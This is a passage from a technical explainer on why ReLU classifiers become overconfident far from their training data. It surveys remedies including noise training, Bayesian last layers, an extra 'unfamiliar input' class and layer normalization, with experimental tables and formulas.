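Pixel values have a limited range, usually from 0 to 1, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely and the theorem does not directly apply. To test how far the effect reaches in practice, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of uniform random noise by a growing factor until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN.

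This scaling usually produces invalid images, so the researchers also moved the pixel values back into the allowed range. The networks were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of these images. At a scaling factor of 8.1, this procedure sets about 88% of the noise values to the maximum, so many of the images must have been nearly blank.

They also measured confidence on noise images without scaling them. They made half of the images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from random pixels, then blurred them and stretched their contrast. The table shows the average confidence of networks trained in the ordinary way.

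| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | Noise | Images from another dataset | Most confident input found near the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 65.4% (Fashion-MNIST) | 100% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 73.2% (CIFAR-10) | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 80.0% (SVHN) | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 57.0% (SVHN) | 100% |

Confidence was lower on noise than on real test images, but still far above the 10% (1% for CIFAR-100) that would be appropriate for an image that belongs to no class. Whether a confidence threshold can filter out the noise depends on the dataset. A threshold that accepts 95% of real test images rejects all the noise for the MNIST network but accepts 82% of it for the CIFAR-10 network.

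For the last column, the researchers used projected gradient descent to look for the most confident prediction within 0.3 per pixel of each noise image. This raised the average confidence to 100% for all four networks, although the resulting images still looked like noise. A network with modest average confidence on noise can therefore still be very confident on similar inputs.

### A network that becomes uncertain

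Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave differently. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms that fade with distance from the training points $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}.$$

Far from every training point, all the terms vanish. The logits become equal, and each of the $K$ classes gets a probability close to $1/K$. Hein and colleagues calculate how far is enough. Let $A$ be the largest value of $\sum_l |w_{kl} - w_{jl}|$ for any two classes. Every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ if the distance $r$ to the nearest training point satisfies

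$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}.$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, all the probabilities are between 9% and 11% once $r$ is at least $2.64$.

Far from the data, an RBF network and a ReLU network can therefore have equally small softmax Jacobian norms, the RBF network because it gives every class a similar probability and the ReLU network because it gives one class nearly all the probability. The norm alone does not distinguish these cases. RBF networks generalize too poorly to replace ReLU networks in practice.

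### Training for low confidence on noise

Another approach is to keep the ReLU network and train it to have low confidence on noise. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalized the logarithm of the network's highest class probability on them. In a second version, they applied adversarial training to the noise images only. They searched within 0.3 per pixel of each noise image for the input with the highest confidence, and penalized the confidence there.

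The table shows the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks. LSUN is a dataset of scenes, here photographs of classrooms.

| Input | Ordinary training | With noise | With worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Most confident input found near noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| SVHN | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
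| LSUN classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Adversarial examples | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

Both methods solved the problem for the noise they trained on, with little effect on test error. Only the second method made the network uncertain about inputs near the noise. It also reduced the network's confidence on adversarial examples, which the network had never seen in training. This may be because adversarial examples, like noise, tend to lie off the data manifold.

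Neither method helped with photographs from CIFAR-100 or LSUN. Noise is easy to tell apart from photographs, so a network can learn to give low confidence on noise without learning to recognize unfamiliar photographs.

The theorem still holds because these are ReLU networks. With worst-case noise, the median scaling factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. On MNIST it rose to $3 \times 10^{15}$, which is too large to matter in practice. After the researchers moved the scaled noise back into the valid range, the SVHN network was still more than 95% confident on half of the images.

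### Averaging over many possible weights

Ordinary training produces a single set of weights. A Bayesian neural network uses a probability distribution over weights and averages the predictions, so disagreement between plausible sets of weights lowers its confidence. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyze this for two classes. They describe the network by a single logit with mean $m$ and variance $v$ over the possible weights. The averaged confidence is approximately

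$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-|z|}}, \qquad z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}.$$

When we scale the input by $\alpha$, the mean and the standard deviation $\sqrt v$ both eventually grow in proportion to $\alpha$. Their ratio therefore approaches a constant, and the confidence approaches a limit below 100%. If the mean is $\alpha$ and the standard deviation is $2\alpha$, this limit is 69%. If the standard deviation is only $\alpha/2$, the limit is 96%, so the network can still be badly overconfident.

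Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to keep the confidence below 100%. They apply the method to trained networks by fitting a Gaussian around their weights, with a width that depends on the curvature of the loss.

In one test, they trained a network to distinguish two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes and showed it noise scaled up by a factor of 100. Treating the last layer this way lowered average confidence on the noise from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the ideal 50%. But confidence on real test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

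The theorem does not cover problems with more than two classes, where the experiments were less consistent. For noise scaled up 2,000 times, the last-layer method lowered confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% on CIFAR-10, but only from 100% to 99.9% on MNIST. A distribution over the weights of all layers lowered confidence on MNIST to 55.6%. The researchers also used noise images to choose the width of the distribution, so scaled noise is a fairly favorable test of the method.

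To make the confidence fall all the way, the variance has to grow faster than $\alpha^2$. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, achieve this by adding infinitely many ReLU units with random output weights of mean zero. With one input $x$, a unit that switches on at $c$ contributes a variance proportional to $(x - c)^2$. If the units switch on at evenly spread points from zero outward, their total variance is proportional to

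$$\int_0^x (x - c)^2\, dc = \frac{x^3}{3}.$$

The added variance is close to zero near the origin, where we can place the data by shifting and rescaling them, so the predictions there barely change. Farther out, it outweighs everything else. If the mean is $\alpha$ and the added variance is $\alpha^3/3$, the confidence is at most about 57% at $\alpha = 100$ and 51% at $\alpha = 10{,}000$. The method also works for several classes, whose probabilities all approach the same value.

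### An extra class for unfamiliar inputs

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, propose a remedy that keeps a single set of weights. They add a class for unfamiliar inputs, with the logit

$$z_{\text{extra}} = \sum_i w_i\, h_i^2 + b, \qquad w_i > 0,$$

where the $h_i$ are the outputs of the last hidden layer. The ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to these outputs, but the extra logit grows with their squares, so it eventually wins.

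We can add such a class, with $w_i = 0.1$ and $b = -5$, to the three-unit network. At $(0.5, 0.25)$ the extra class has a probability of only 0.2%. At $(5, 2.5)$ its logit is only $2.35$, and the network is still more than 99% confident in class B. At $(10, 5)$ its logit is $27.1$, compared with $19$ for class B, and its probability is 99.97%. The guarantee applies only to inputs that are far enough away, and the distance required depends on the weights.

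PreLoad also trains its extra class on 300,000 varied images to make it useful at ordinary distances. The experiments compared PreLoad with several other methods, including Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to give every class the same probability on such images, an ordinary extra class, whose logit does not use squares, and a Gaussian mixture, which models where the last hidden layer's outputs usually lie.

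The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar inputs that each method mistook for CIFAR-10 images when its threshold was set to accept 95% of genuine ones. The last column gives the average over six test sets, including other image datasets and unscaled noise.

| Method | Noise scaled up 10,000 times | Noise moved 10,000 in a random direction | Inputs of ordinary size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 99.7% | 51.1% |
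| Outlier Exposure | 100% | 100% | 11.7% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 40% | 5.7% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 0% | 6.0% |

A method that works near the training data can fail far from it, and vice versa. Outlier Exposure works fairly well on ordinary images but fails completely on inputs far from the training data, while the Gaussian mixture does the opposite. PreLoad does well on both, but on inputs of ordinary size it is no better than a standard extra class. Its squared logit therefore solves the problem far from the data, and the additional training images probably explain most of the improvement closer to it.

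Layer normalization also rules out confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. It rescales the values in a layer, separately for each input, to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Later layers therefore receive values of limited size, and the logits stay bounded. Confidence can still be very high, since with two classes a gap of 10 between the logits gives 99.995%. Rashid and colleagues note that batch normalization keeps the logits bounded on the training set but not necessarily on test inputs.

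### Continuing a line or returning to a constant

When a ReLU network predicts a number, its prediction eventually becomes linear along any ray, because the network has a finite number of linear regions. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that this happens soon after the ray leaves the training data.

The analysis covers infinitely wide two-layer networks trained with squared loss and infinitesimal steps. At a distance $t$ along a ray, the slope of the prediction differs from its limit by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. In experiments with ordinary networks of various widths and depths, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variance in predictions outside the training range.

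A ReLU network can't extrapolate most nonlinear functions. Suppose it learns $x^2$ from examples between $-1$ and $1$, then continues in a straight line from $x = 1$ with the slope there, which is 2. At $x = 10$ it predicts $1 + 2 \times 9 = 19$, but the correct value is 100.

The network may not extrapolate correctly even when the target function is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that it learns a linear function correctly everywhere, given enough examples, if the training data cover every direction from the origin. When the data left out some directions, for example because one input was always positive, the errors outside the training range were much larger. They compare this to an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing.

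*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports what looks like the opposite behavior, with predictions moving toward a constant as inputs became less similar to the training data. This constant was usually close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input, which is the average training value for squared loss and the frequency of each class in the training data for cross-entropy. The pattern appeared in convolutional networks and transformers, on images and text.

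In their explanation, a trained layer's weight matrix responds mainly to a few directions, which are also the directions where the training data produce large activations. Unfamiliar inputs are less aligned with these directions. For example, suppose an MNIST digit, rescaled to length 28, has a component of 14 along one of them. A random vector of the same length typically has a component of only $28/\sqrt{784} = 1$. After several layers, little of the input's effect remains, and the output depends mostly on the biases. Kang and colleagues found that the biases alone produced approximately the best constant prediction.

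Both results can hold because they concern different distances. The theory of Kang and colleagues limits the length of the input vector, and their experiments used ordinary images and text. Even if the network responds only weakly to an unfamiliar input, scaling up the input eventually makes that response dominate the output. Suppose that scaling such an input by $\alpha$ makes the logit of one class exceed that of the other by $0.1\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the network is 52.5% confident, close to the best constant prediction of 50% for two equally common classes. At $\alpha = 100$ the difference is 10, and the confidence is 99.995%.

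Reversion to a constant could also explain part of the higher Jacobian norm on random ellipses. Without biases, weak activations produce nearly equal logits, where softmax is steep. Nobody has tested this explanation on those networks, and it would not explain the higher density of transitions.

Predictions often revert only partway to the constant. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network still averaged 82.5% confidence on noise, while the constant would give 10%. Predictions also don't always move toward the constant. On MNIST, adversarial examples produced larger activations than the original digits and moved the predictions farther from it. When Kang and colleagues added scattered noisy pixels to photographs of faces, an age-estimation network predicted older ages. They suspect that the network treated the uneven texture as wrinkles.

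A designer can use this reversion by choosing the constant. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a network predicted the reward for each answer: $1$ for the correct class, $-4$ for a wrong one and $0$ for declining to answer. Always choosing the same class earns an average of $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$ on the training data, so the best constant prediction favors declining. As the researchers added more noise to the images, the network declined more often, while an ordinary classifier kept answering.

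### Real data from a different source

Unlike noise, real data from a new source usually have a correct answer, so we can check whether the network still finds it. Kang and colleagues tested networks on sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, on images of skin lesions from patients in other countries, and on product reviews by new groups of users. The predictions moved closer to the constant, which shows that they became more cautious but not how accurate they were. From the new users' reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the misclassified ones, so the result doesn't show how the network behaves on such reviews in general.

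The reward experiment comes closer to measuring how useful the predictions are. It used OfficeHome, with product pictures for training and photographs, clip art and paintings for testing. The network that could decline to answer earned more reward than the ordinary classifier, and its advantage grew as the test images differed more from the training images. The advantage came from making fewer penalized mistakes, which doesn't require more correct answers.

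Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, tested whether a more stable output also makes predictions more accurate outside the training data. They proved that a single layer normalization anywhere in an infinitely wide network trained to convergence keeps the expected output bounded for every input. Without it, the output can grow without limit for some training sets. The bound increases with the number of training examples and can be very loose.

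In their first test on real data, the researchers trained networks with two hidden layers to predict a structural property of proteins from nine measurements. The training set contained only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms. The researchers report $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

| Model | Smaller proteins, as in training | Larger proteins |
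|---|---|---|
| Network without layer normalization | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Network with layer normalization in the first layer | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| XGBoost (a method based on decision trees) | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The three models were almost equally accurate on familiar proteins, so a test on those would not have revealed the difference. Layer normalization removed most of the loss on larger proteins, mainly by preventing extreme predictions. Errors still grew with protein size, but more slowly.

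The second test was to estimate people's ages from photographs. The researchers trained the networks on faces with four ethnicity labels and tested them on faces from the remaining category, "Others". The best network with layer normalization did better on these faces than the network without it, but its $R^2$ was still only 0.47, compared with 0.68 on the groups it had trained on.

Both tasks involve predicting a number, so they don't show that layer normalization would help a classifier choose the right class. A bounded output can also be the wrong choice. When Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on a straight line, the ordinary ReLU network continued it beyond the data, while the networks with layer normalization leveled off.
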